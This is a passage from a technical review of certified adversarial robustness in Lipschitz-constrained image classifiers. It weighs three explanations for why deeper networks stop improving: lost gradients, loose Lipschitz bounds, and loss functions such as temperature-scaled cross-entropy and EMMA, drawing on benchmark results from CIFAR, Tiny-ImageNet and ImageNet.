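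For certified accuracy, the best evidence is a comparison of ways to constrain the convolutions. Li and colleagues trained both their small and their large CIFAR-10 network with several methods. One of these, RK-L2NE, divides the weights by an easily computed upper bound on the spectral norm, which often leaves the true norm well below 1. These are the certified accuracies at 36/255:

| Convolutions | Small network | Large network |
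|---|---|---|
| Divided by an upper bound (RK-L2NE) | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Divided by spectral norm | 48.0% | 53.6% |
| Orthogonal (BCOP) | 50.0% | 58.3% |

The large network scored 8.3 points higher than the small one with orthogonal convolutions and 5.6 points higher with spectral normalization, but 1.3 points lower with RK-L2NE. The explanation predicts this if each layer loses some of the gradient, although the large network is also wider.

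The evidence for the activations is weaker. Li and colleagues say only that MinMax worked best in practice. Singla and colleagues gained 5.8 points at 108/255 with a 15-layer LipConvnet on CIFAR-10, but they added the Householder activation and certificate regularization at the same time. The benefit of MinMax also seems to depend on the Lipschitz constraint. Anil and colleagues trained an ordinary wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured 94.6% clean accuracy with MinMax and 95.3% with ReLU.

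### Deep networks that preserve gradients still stalled

The LipConvnets described earlier are a good test because they combine orthogonal convolutions with MinMax, and so preserve gradient length almost by construction. Li and colleagues point out that a layer with more outputs than inputs is an exception, since it must shorten gradients in some directions. Usually only the first layer does this, so the shortening should not grow with depth.

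Preserving gradient length may be necessary for good deep networks, but it is not sufficient. SOC, BCOP and Cayley layers all preserve it, yet the networks built with them all got worse beyond 10 or 20 layers. At 40 layers, their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were up to 26 points apart. Gradient preservation cannot explain that difference, because all three types of layer have it.

Orthogonality can also create difficulties. Li and colleagues prove that the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of many separate pieces, at least 8,450 for 2 × 2 kernels with 64 channels. Gradient descent moves in small steps and cannot cross between pieces, so the starting point limits which convolutions it can reach. BCOP addresses this by doubling the number of channels, which quadruples the parameters. A single piece then contains an equivalent of every convolution that the construction can produce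 at the original width.

### Is preservation necessary?

Several successful layers can shorten vectors, including CPL and SLL blocks and the almost orthogonal layer (AOL) that Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 of 64.0% for the largest AOL network and 65.8% for the largest SLL network, compared with 62.6% for a 20-layer SOC network and 61.4% for a large Cayley network. These results make it hard to argue that exact orthogonality is essential, but they don't show that it is a handicap, because the networks differ in size and training loss and the SLL figure comes from before the erratum.

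The linearity theorem does not apply to CPL and SLL, even though both use ReLU, because it assumes that every path to the output goes through the activations. A residual block also has a path around them. In one dimension, a CPL block can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, analyse what such networks can approximate in general.

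A defender of the gradient explanation could also reply that CPL, SLL and AOL layers end training nearly orthogonal, though nothing forces them to. Their formulas allow this. AOL starts with a free matrix V and divides each column by the square root of a number that depends on how much the column overlaps with the others:

W = V·D^(−1/2), with Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ.

If the columns of V are perpendicular, W preserves length exactly. If V has two columns of length 1 with an inner product of c, the singular values of W are 1 and √((1 − c)/(1 + c)). The smaller value is the fraction of length the layer keeps in its worst direction. It is 0.58 when c is 0.5, and even a slight overlap of 0.05 reduces it to 0.95. Similarly, an SLL block preserves length everywhere if its neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular, because every active neuron then contributes a reflection. To preserve length, CPL also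 needs the vectors to be equally long.

Training could therefore reduce the loss of gradient length by making these vectors more perpendicular. Measuring the singular values of the trained layers' Jacobians would show whether it does. It may not, because spectral normalization also permits orthogonal layers, and Li and colleagues found that training with it moved the layers away from orthogonality.

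### Starting near the identity

Another possible reason deep LipConvnets fail is that an orthogonal layer preserves a gradient's length but can turn it in any direction. In a 40-layer network, the gradient that reaches the first layer depends on the rotations in all the other layers, and every training step changes those rotations. If each layer is close to the identity, the gradient reaches the first layer pointing in nearly its original direction.

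Residual blocks with small corrections start out close to the identity. Hu, Leino and colleagues applied the same idea to orthogonal layers. Their layer takes a free matrix V and orthogonalizes I + V instead of V, using the Cholesky decomposition, a fast way to get the same result as the Gram–Schmidt process. A small V then gives a layer close to the identity, which they say can make training more effective when a network stacks several such layers. The layer preserves gradient length whether it orthogonalizes V or I + V, so any such benefit must come from something else.

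A plain network may also be able to get this benefit without an identity path. SOC and Cayley layers equal the identity when their free parameters are zero, so a plain network with small enough initial parameters could start near the identity. In *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) studied skip connections and initialization as separate choices in networks with exactly orthogonal layers. They report that deep orthogonal networks, including ResNets and WideResNets, performed substantially better than the shallow ones that earlier researchers had used.

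Identity paths did not remove the limit on depth, however. LiResNet has one in every block, but Hu, Leino and colleagues note that adding blocks beyond about a dozen brings diminishing returns, at which point the network still cannot overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that small errors in each block's Lipschitz bound multiply as the network gets deeper.

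## Second explanation: loose bounds multiply with depth

Hu, Leino and colleagues suspected that slack, the gap between the computed and the true Lipschitz constant, limits useful depth because it multiplies from block to block. If the bound for every block is 2% too high, the product is 1.27 times too high after 12 blocks and 2.04 times too high after 36. Every certified radius shrinks by the same factor. An image that would get a radius of 72/255 with exact bounds gets only 35/255 with 36 blocks, so it is not certified at 36/255.

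Slack can also do harm during training. Under Lipschitz regularization, training has to push the computed bound down even when the true constant is already low. The network then becomes smoother than robustness requires and fits the data less well. Hu, Leino and colleagues hypothesized that slack over-regularizes very deep networks in this way and destroys their capacity, but they did not measure the slack in their trained networks.

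The two effects should differ in clean accuracy. If slack only shrinks certificates, a deep network should still classify well but certify fewer of its correct predictions. If slack distorts training, clean accuracy should fall as well.

### The bound for an ordinary residual block

An ordinary residual block computes r(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small network with its own activation. If K bounds the Lipschitz constant of g, then

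‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K) · ‖x − x′‖.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same bound from a general rule for networks with branches. The bound can be far too high. If g(x) = −0.5x, the block halves every distance, so its true constant is 0.5, but K is also 0.5, which makes the bound 1.5. Twelve such blocks in sequence shrink distances by a factor of 4,096, but the product of their bounds allows distances to grow by a factor of about 130.

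*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) adds a lower limit. If K is below 1, a block multiplies any distance by at least 1 − K. With K = 0.1, a stack of 36 blocks could therefore multiply a distance by anything from 0.02 to 31, and the certificate has to be calculated from the worst case, 31.

*Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the LiResNet paper, argued that the true constant is usually well below 1 + K. The bound is exact only if the block's most-stretched input and the resulting output point in the same direction. This is unlikely because random vectors in high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If g turns every vector by 90° and multiplies its length by K, the block's constant is √(1 + K²). For K = 0.1, this is 1.005 instead of 1.1. Over 12 blocks, the constants multiply to 1.06 instead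 of 3.14.

This argument is only suggestive, because a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, not a typical one. Training also doesn't produce random corrections, and it could tighten the bound by aligning g(x) with x in the directions that matter.

A better calculation can also remove some of the slack without changing the block. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, split the activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU, this is σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A residual block x + Gσ(Wx) then equals

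(I + ½GW)x + ½G|Wx|,

and its constant is at most ‖I + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖. This is never more than the old bound of 1 + ‖G‖·‖W‖. For x − ReLU(x), which equals x for negative inputs and 0 otherwise, the old bound is 2 and the new one is 1, which is exact.

CPL avoids the problem by using the same weights on both sides of the activation. The rule for sums would give every CPL block a bound of 3, but Meunier and colleagues' proof gives 1. The slack therefore comes from bounding the two paths separately, not from the residual connection itself.

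### How LiResNet removes the slack inside a block

LiResNet has no activation in the correction, so the identity and the convolution merge into one convolution. If the correction is −0.5x, the merged kernel has 0.5 at its centre, and its spectral norm is 0.5, the true Lipschitz constant. An activation between x and the sum would prevent them from merging. LiResNet applies MinMax after the sum, where it doesn't affect the merging or the block's bound.

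Stopping power iteration early underestimates the norm rather than adding slack, and such errors also multiply with depth. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above and so avoids this problem.

With the scaling that Hu and colleagues borrowed from earlier residual networks without normalization layers, a network with L blocks computes

y = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x)

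in each block, where β holds one learned factor per channel. The 1/√L keeps the features from growing as blocks add up. Suppose that each unscaled correction is as long as its input and perpendicular to it. Every block then doubles the squared length, and after 36 blocks the features are 262,144 times as long as at the start. With the scaling, each block multiplies the squared length by only 1 + 1/36, and the features end up 1.6 times as long.

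Even with the scaling, the Lipschitz bound can still be large in the worst case. If β·Conv has norm 1 and its output always points in the same direction as its input, each of the 36 blocks stretches its input by a factor of 1 + 1/6, and the whole stack stretches it by a factor of 257. Lipschitz regularization is still needed to prevent this growth.

A plain network of the same width and kernel size can compute anything LiResNet can. The skip connection helps training by starting each block close to the identity, and it also changes the step size. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by a roughly fixed amount, and the factor β/√L shrinks the resulting change in the merged kernel. Each block therefore changes more slowly in a deeper network, which may limit the combined change across all blocks.

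The identity path in an ordinary residual network can bypass many activations, but in LiResNet it passes through MinMax after every block. MinMax preserves the gradient's norm, whereas ReLU in the same position would remove part of the signal each time.

### Plain, ordinary residual and linear residual networks

Hu and colleagues trained all three designs with the same loss, the same Lipschitz regularization and 256 channels. Their ordinary residual block has two convolutions with a MinMax between them, and they started its β at zero because this worked best. The table shows certified accuracy (%) at 36/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

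| Dataset | Blocks | Plain | Ordinary residual | Linear residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 (77.9) | 60.3 (74.2) | 65.5 (79.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 (72.5) | 60.0 (74.0) | 66.3 (80.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1 (73.9) | 66.6 (81.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 (51.8) | 33.5 (48.4) | 37.2 (53.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 (50.6) | 33.5 (48.1) | 37.8 (54.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6 (48.2) | 38.0 (54.3) |

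The linear residual network is best at every depth and is the only one that improves with more blocks. Its lead over the plain network cannot come from a tighter bound, because the two networks can compute the same functions and power iteration bounds their convolutions in the same way. So the 7.1-point difference on CIFAR-10 at 12 blocks must come from training. The plain network's failure to converge at 18 blocks fits the first explanation, lost gradients, better than this one.

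Of the two residual designs, the ordinary residual network has twice as many convolutions per block, yet its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 5 to 7 points lower. However, adding blocks barely changes its accuracy, whereas slack that multiplied freely would lower it with each block. A likely reason is that training keeps the corrections small. With β at zero, the bound for the block is exactly 1, and any useful correction raises it. The network can avoid slack by keeping the corrections near zero, but then the extra blocks contribute little.

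Clean accuracy supports this reading. On CIFAR-10, every network that converged has clean accuracy 13 to 15 points above its certified accuracy, whichever block it uses. The ordinary residual networks classify fewer images correctly to begin with, as the over-regularization version of the hypothesis implies, and they do not certify an unusually small share of their correct predictions.

The first version of Hu and colleagues' paper makes the same comparison with 128 channels. The published version doubled the width and enlarged the neck, and its linear residual networks scored about 2 points higher on CIFAR-10. The ordinary residual networks gained only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so they also benefited little from the extra width.

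A smaller experiment with transformer-like networks found an effect in the same direction. Hu and colleagues first replaced attention, which has no Lipschitz bound, with a fixed learned mixing of image positions. They then replaced the feed-forward part of the transformer layer, which is an ordinary residual block, with a linear residual one. This second change raised certified accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100.

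Neither comparison changes only the bound. A linear correction also removes an activation and a convolution, and the remaining convolution may be easier to train. A cleaner test would keep the ordinary block and train it with a tighter bound. Fazlyab and colleagues' formula requires an activation that acts on each value separately, so it would need changes to suit Hu and colleagues' version of the block, which uses MinMax, an activation that acts on pairs.

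### How much depth and width add

Hu and colleagues extended the linear residual network to 36 blocks at a constant width of 256 channels. These are the certified accuracies at 36/255:

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.3% |
| 18 | 66.6% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 66.8% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| 30 | 66.9% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
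| 36 | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.4% |

They also varied the width at a constant depth of 12 blocks:

| Dataset | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.5% | 37.5% | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.7% | 29.8% | 30.0% | 30.6% |

Using six times as many blocks adds 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, and more than half of that gain comes from the first doubling. Hu and colleagues average their results over five runs, so a gain of 1.4 points is real, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points could be chance. The network with 12 blocks and 256 channels gets 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet in one table and 30.0% in the other. The peak at 24 blocks on Tiny-ImageNet and the small drop after it could therefore be chance too.

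Depth and width do not cost the same number of parameters. At 9W² weights per block of width W, these changes add the following to the main body:

| Change | Added weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 blocks, 256 channels | 3.5 million | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 12 to 36 blocks, 256 channels | 14.2 million | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 64 to 128 channels, 12 blocks | 1.3 million | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
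| 128 to 256 channels, 12 blocks | 5.3 million | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 256 to 512 channels, 12 blocks | 21.2 million | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

Starting from 12 blocks and 256 channels, tripling the depth or doubling the width raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points, but tripling the depth adds a third fewer weights. Among smaller networks, one with 12 blocks and 128 channels certifies about the same share of CIFAR-10 images as one with 6 blocks and 256 channels (65.6% and 65.5%), with half as many weights in its main body. This count leaves out the stem and neck, which grow with width but not with depth, so it slightly understates how many more weights the wider network has.

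On Tiny-ImageNet, doubling the width from 256 to 512 channels added 0.6 points, while going from 12 to 36 blocks added almost nothing. Hu and colleagues conclude that width improves performance more steadily than depth. The Tiny-ImageNet results support this, but the effects of width and depth differ little on the two CIFAR datasets. Increasing either one gives diminishing returns for each added weight. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson later wrote that the gains from larger networks of this period quickly reached a plateau.

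Hu and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against depth on CIFAR-100 to show the advantage of LiResNet. In their plot, BCOP, SOC and Cayley networks get worse beyond some depth, while LiResNet keeps improving. They took the other networks' results from the best figures in earlier publications instead of retraining the networks. LiResNet had a different loss and layout, and it was trained for 800 epochs, while Singla and Feizi had trained their SOC networks for 200, so the gap between the curves does not measure the effect of the residual block.

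The shapes of the curves are more informative than their heights, but they don't show a large gain from depth either. The SOC networks with the Householder activation and certificate regularization gained 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 between 5 and 20 layers, and LiResNet gained 1.2 between 6 and 30 blocks. LiResNet then leveled off at 36 blocks, whereas the SOC networks lost 2.2 points between 20 and 40 layers.

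### The first ImageNet certificates

Hu and colleagues also reported the first deterministic certified accuracy on ImageNet. In the first version of the paper, a network with 18 blocks and 588 channels reached 23.0% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1 on the test images. They derived this radius by scaling the CIFAR radius of 36/255 with the side length of the image, from 32 to 224 pixels.

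The published network has a certified accuracy of 35.0% and a clean accuracy of 45.6%. Hu, Leino and colleagues report the certified figure at a radius of 36/255, which is not the radius used for the 14.2% result, so the increase does not measure progress at a fixed radius. A radius of 36/255 is also a weaker requirement at this image size than on CIFAR, because a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, changes each by less than a tenth of a level.

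These experiments were practical because the linear residual block needs few computing resources. Hu and colleagues say that BCOP, SOC and Cayley networks could in theory handle images of this size but do not easily fit into memory. LiResNet uses ordinary convolutions, and its stem reduces the image to a 16 × 16 grid in a single step. Training still took 400 epochs on eight A100 GPUs. The ImageNet result is evidence that the design scales to large images and many classes, but not that additional blocks helped there, because it comes without a comparison across depths.

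### Slack between layers

Even with an exact bound for every layer, the product of the bounds can be higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) explains why. Each weight matrix stretches one input direction most and maps it to some output direction. The product is exact only if the activation then turns this output direction into the one that the next matrix stretches most. Usually it cannot, so no single input gets the maximum stretch in every layer. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) obtains tighter constants by analysing the layers together.

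Scaman and Virmaux calculated the effect for random directions and matrices that stretch one direction far more than all others. ReLU can help the main output direction of one matrix match the direction the next matrix stretches most, by switching off the coordinates where their signs differ. In a very wide layer, the remaining coordinates give an overlap of 1/π, so each activation lowers the true constant by a factor of π compared with the product. Five linear layers have four activations between them, which makes the product about π⁴, or 97, times too high. The same calculation gives 1/π for MinMax, although it can only swap or keep each pair of coordinates.

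Fazlyab and colleagues measured slack in trained networks by comparing the product with their tighter bound, which follows the linear parts across several layers. For a seven-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the product was 2,760 and the tighter bound was 420. For a ten-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, they were 2,057 and 60, so the product was at least 34 times too high. That is a slack of 42% per layer, far more than the 2% in the opening example. The choice of bound can determine whether a network has any useful certificates. At a radius of 1.58, the MNIST network's certified accuracy was barely 1% with the product and 63.4% with the tighter bound.

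But Fazlyab and colleagues trained these networks with the tighter bound, so nothing kept the product low. Training with the product favors weights that make it accurate, such as those of orthogonal layers. An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so the product's accuracy doesn't depend on whether consecutive layers stretch the same direction most. If the convolutions in LiResNet end training nearly orthogonal, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report for AOL, CPL and SLL layers, the slack between its layers may be small.

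The tighter bound also did not consistently help once training could adapt to it. On CIFAR-10, Fazlyab and colleagues certified 64.2% of images with a network of six convolutions and two fully connected layers, compared with 58.4% for the GloRo network of the same design. However, they had also changed the loss, and Hu and colleagues later reached 64.0% with six plain convolutional blocks and the ordinary product. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the measured slack was largest, Fazlyab and colleagues certified only 18.0%, compared with 22.4% for the GloRo network.

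### What happens when the layers have no slack

Hu, Leino and colleagues came closer to isolating slack in an experiment on a LiResNet with eight additional fully connected layers, trained with generated data. They changed only how they controlled the Lipschitz constant of the fully connected layers. Certified accuracies are again at 36/255.

| Fully connected layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
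| Lipschitz regularization | 77.0% | 48.2% |
| Orthogonal, Cayley | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| Orthogonal, matrix exponential | 78.1% | 49.8% |
| Orthogonal, Cholesky | 78.1% | 50.1% |

All three orthogonal versions did better than regularization, by 0.2 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 to 1.9 on CIFAR-100. Slack may explain some of this gap, but the Cayley and Cholesky layers are both exactly orthogonal, and on CIFAR-10 they differ by almost as much as the best orthogonal version differs from regularization. How easily the optimizer can use a layer seems to matter about as much as slack. Hu, Leino and colleagues also found that the regularized version clearly lagged early in training but then caught up with some of the orthogonal versions. They attribute this to the time regularization takes to make large layers nearly orthogonal.

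If slack grew with depth and shrank the certificates, certified accuracy should fall further behind accuracy under attack in deeper networks. *Scaling in Depth* reports both figures for a LiResNet with 6 blocks and 128 channels and for one with 18 blocks and 256 channels. The gap is 6.9 points for both networks on CIFAR-10, but it grows from 8.0 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-100 and from 6.8 to 7.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. These changes are small for three times as many blocks, which is evidence against a large build-up of slack in the trained networks. It is not evidence against over-regularization, since training may have kept slack down in a way that reduced accuracy.

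The same source lists a gap of 8.5 points for Trockman and Kolter's plain Cayley network, whose orthogonal convolutions individually have no slack. Different teams ran the attacks, so the comparison with LiResNet is rough. Still, a gap of several points can occur without slack inside the layers.

LipConvnets provide the strongest evidence against loose bounds as a general explanation. If a network consists of square orthogonal layers and MinMax, its Jacobian is orthogonal at almost every input, so the product bound of 1 is exact at any depth. LipConvnets nearly fit this description, but their certified accuracy stopped improving at 10 to 30 layers and often fell at greater depths.

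Slack can still arise between orthogonal layers of different sizes. Suppose one layer copies a single value v into two coordinates, as (v/√2, v/√2), and the next layer passes on only the first. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but together they multiply v by 0.71. A LipConvnet can have this kind of slack because it expands the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image to about 33,000 in its first stage and then narrows them to 1,024. But the sizes follow the same pattern in all LipConvnets, from 5 to 40 layers, and the layers added for depth have equal input and output sizes, so they create no further slack of this kind.

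Certificates can be too small even when the Lipschitz bound is exact. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) studied networks with activations such as ReLU and MinMax, whose decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. Around a corner, the points at distance ε from the boundary form a rounded surface, but the points where the certificate reaches ε form flat pieces parallel to the boundary that meet in another corner. The points between these two surfaces are robust at radius ε but are not certified at that radius.

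This region becomes very large in high dimensions. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular flat pieces meet, and a cube of side ε opposite it, with one vertex at the corner. In the simplest network with this boundary, the certificate at radius ε fails everywhere in the cube. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube really is within ε of the corner, but in ten dimensions only 0.25% is, and the cube's farthest point is 3.2ε away.

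A network can reduce the loss by using more flat pieces to approximate the rounded surface. Leino proves that for every decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and certifies every robust point, so the loss is not inherent in Lipschitz certificates. A piecewise linear network can only approximate such a function, and needs more capacity to do so. More layers could provide the necessary pieces, but they could also create new corners in the boundary, so this source of lost certificates does not by itself favour shallow networks.

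## Third explanation: bounded outputs and the wrong loss

A 1-Lipschitz network's margins are bounded, however many layers it has. If the network correctly classifies two images that have different labels and are a distance D apart, their certified regions cannot overlap, because a point in both would need two predictions. The certified radii r₁ and r₂ therefore sum to at most D, so at least one of them is at most D/2. The margin is √2 times the radius, so that image's margin is at most 0.71·D.

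An ordinary network can double all its margins by doubling the weights of its last layer. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove that an unconstrained network can drive the usual classification loss to zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. A 1-Lipschitz network therefore can never reach zero loss, and they suggest that this is why people think such networks lack expressive power. On this view, the problem is the loss rather than the networks, because the loss suits scores that can grow indefinitely and misdirects training when scores are bounded.

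### Cross-entropy with small margins

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability p of the true class:

loss = −log p, with p = exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ).

Suppose the true class leads all its rivals by 0.6 and the rivals are level with each other. This margin certifies a radius of 0.424, just enough for 108/255. The loss depends on the number of classes:

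| Classes | Loss for guessing | Loss at margin 0.6 | Same, scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.78 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 4.01 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.31 | 1.25 |

With unscaled scores, an image certified at the largest of the three usual CIFAR radii has a loss not far below that of a guess. Its gradient is also almost as large as a misclassified image's. The gradient with respect to the true class's score is proportional to 1 − p, which, with 10 classes, is 0.83 for the certified image and 0.94 for an image whose true class trails nine rivals by 0.6. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes these values to 0.02 and 1.00, so nearly all the gradient comes from the misclassified image.

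### Temperature

Béthune and colleagues call the multiplier the temperature, τ, although most other work divides by the temperature. They attribute part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to common software's default of τ = 1. Raising τ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant.

For two classes, with a single score f(x) and a label y of 1 or −1, the loss at small τ is approximately

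log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2.

Minimizing this maximizes the average of y·f(x), so an extra 0.1 counts equally on a safely classified image and on a misclassified one. The function with the best average can therefore classify badly. On a dataset that Béthune and colleagues construct with 20 points per class, its accuracy cannot exceed 52.5%. At large τ, training concentrates on images near or beyond the decision boundary. This brings accuracy on the training images close to its maximum but does little to enlarge margins that are already positive.

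They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, at six temperatures:

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
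| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The best temperature is 2 at a radius of 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. A bad choice lowers certified accuracy by far more than any change in depth has raised it. The default of 1 is reasonable for certified accuracy here, but poor for clean accuracy.

Temperature also affects how much of a network's robustness the certificate captures. At τ = 8, the network's accuracy under attack at 36/255 was 52.5%, 21.8 points above its certified accuracy. At τ = 0.25, the gap was 2.5 points. Changing the loss alone narrowed the gap, although a gap of this kind looks like slack in the Lipschitz bound.

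In another test, Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels and trained a small fully connected network to memorize them. With cross-entropy at τ = 256, the network reached 99.9% accuracy on those images but only 38.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. They then trained the same design with a loss that rewards a larger average margin and heavily penalizes any margin below a chosen value. This network reached 99.8% accuracy and 91% certified accuracy. The first network could therefore have had larger margins, but its loss had stopped rewarding them.

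### Offset and last-layer normalization

A loss can also demand a particular margin directly. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, trained their AOL networks with a loss that Brau and colleagues write as

loss = t · CrossEntropy(softmax((f(x) − m·e_y)/t), y),

where e_y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The offset m handicaps the true class, so an image whose margin is below m looks misclassified to the loss. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the usual choice is √2 times the target radius, or 0.20 for 36/255. The temperature t divides the scores, and the t in front keeps the size of the gradient from changing with it. Brau and colleagues report that a larger t raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy, in agreement with the table above.

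The AOL results have the profile that one would expect from such a loss. These are CIFAR-10 figures from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, who retrained LiResNet themselves and took the other two from the literature:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL XL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
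| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |

AOL and CPL are level at 36/255, but AOL is 16 points ahead at 108/255. LiResNet beats AOL at the smallest radius, ties at the middle one and loses at the largest. The networks differ in more than their loss, so the loss may not explain the whole pattern. Still, a ranking at 36/255 alone could partly reflect which radius each team trained for.

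Last-layer normalization, which Singla and colleagues tested, loosens the limit on the scores. In a strictly 1-Lipschitz network, the last weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1. If several classes have similar weight vectors, those vectors must therefore be shorter than 1, which shrinks their scores. Last-layer normalization instead fixes every class's vector at length 1, and training sets only the angles between them. The certificate then divides the lead of class j over class i by ‖w_j − w_i‖, as in GloRo networks. For perpendicular vectors this distance is √2, the same as in the general rule. At an angle of 60° it is 1, so a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.6 instead of 0.42. LiResNet also uses this normalization, although it made little difference in most of the LipConvnets.

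### EMMA

The GloRo loss acts on one competing class at a time, the one closest to overtaking the correct class. Hu and colleagues found that the closest competitor changes often when there are many classes. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Training can therefore push one competitor away and leave another as the closest.

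Their alternative, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), handicaps the true class against every rival at once. It first computes the radius already certified against each class i, then limits it to the range from 0 to the target ε:

κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ)/K_yᵢ, ε̃ᵢ = κᵢ limited to [0, ε],

loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + ε̃ᵢ·K_yᵢ) ].

Here K_yᵢ bounds how fast the true class's lead over class i can change, and ε̃ is 0 for the true class. Suppose K is 1, the target radius is 0.28, and three other classes score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 below the true class. EMMA adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28 to their scores, so the first two tie with the true class and the third remains 0.22 below it. EMMA adds nothing to a class that scores above the true class, so the loss on a misclassified image starts as ordinary cross-entropy. The required radius then grows with the radius the network has already certified, up to the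 target. Training treats ε̃ᵢ as a constant because otherwise fᵢ + ε̃ᵢ·K_yᵢ would equal f_y and fᵢ would drop out of the gradient.

Hu and colleagues also tried requiring the full radius from the start. This constrained the network more, so they had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce the training radius to avoid underfitting. These changes could cause robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images falls while the fit to the training images improves. Overall performance was worse than with EMMA.

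They compared EMMA with GloRo's version of TRADES, an earlier loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Both the plain network and LiResNet had 12 blocks and 256 channels. The table shows the change in certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from switching to EMMA, with the change in clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Classes | Plain network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | +0.4 (+0.8) | +0.1 (+0.8) |
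| CIFAR-100 | 100 | +1.0 (−2.8) | +0.5 (−3.6) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | +0.8 (−2.2) | +1.2 (−2.2) |

The last gain for LiResNet is 1.5 points if calculated from the other figure that Hu and colleagues give for the same network. As they predicted, EMMA helps more with 100 or 200 classes than with 10. But with the larger numbers of classes it also lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points, so part of the gain may be a shift toward robustness that a different weighting in TRADES could have produced. Results at several radii would help to separate such a shift from an improvement in the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

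### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues assume that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot have large margins everywhere, and that training should not keep increasing margins that are already large enough. In their networks, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the reward for large margins. They attribute this to limited capacity, though the distance between differently labelled images also limits the margins, whatever the network's capacity.

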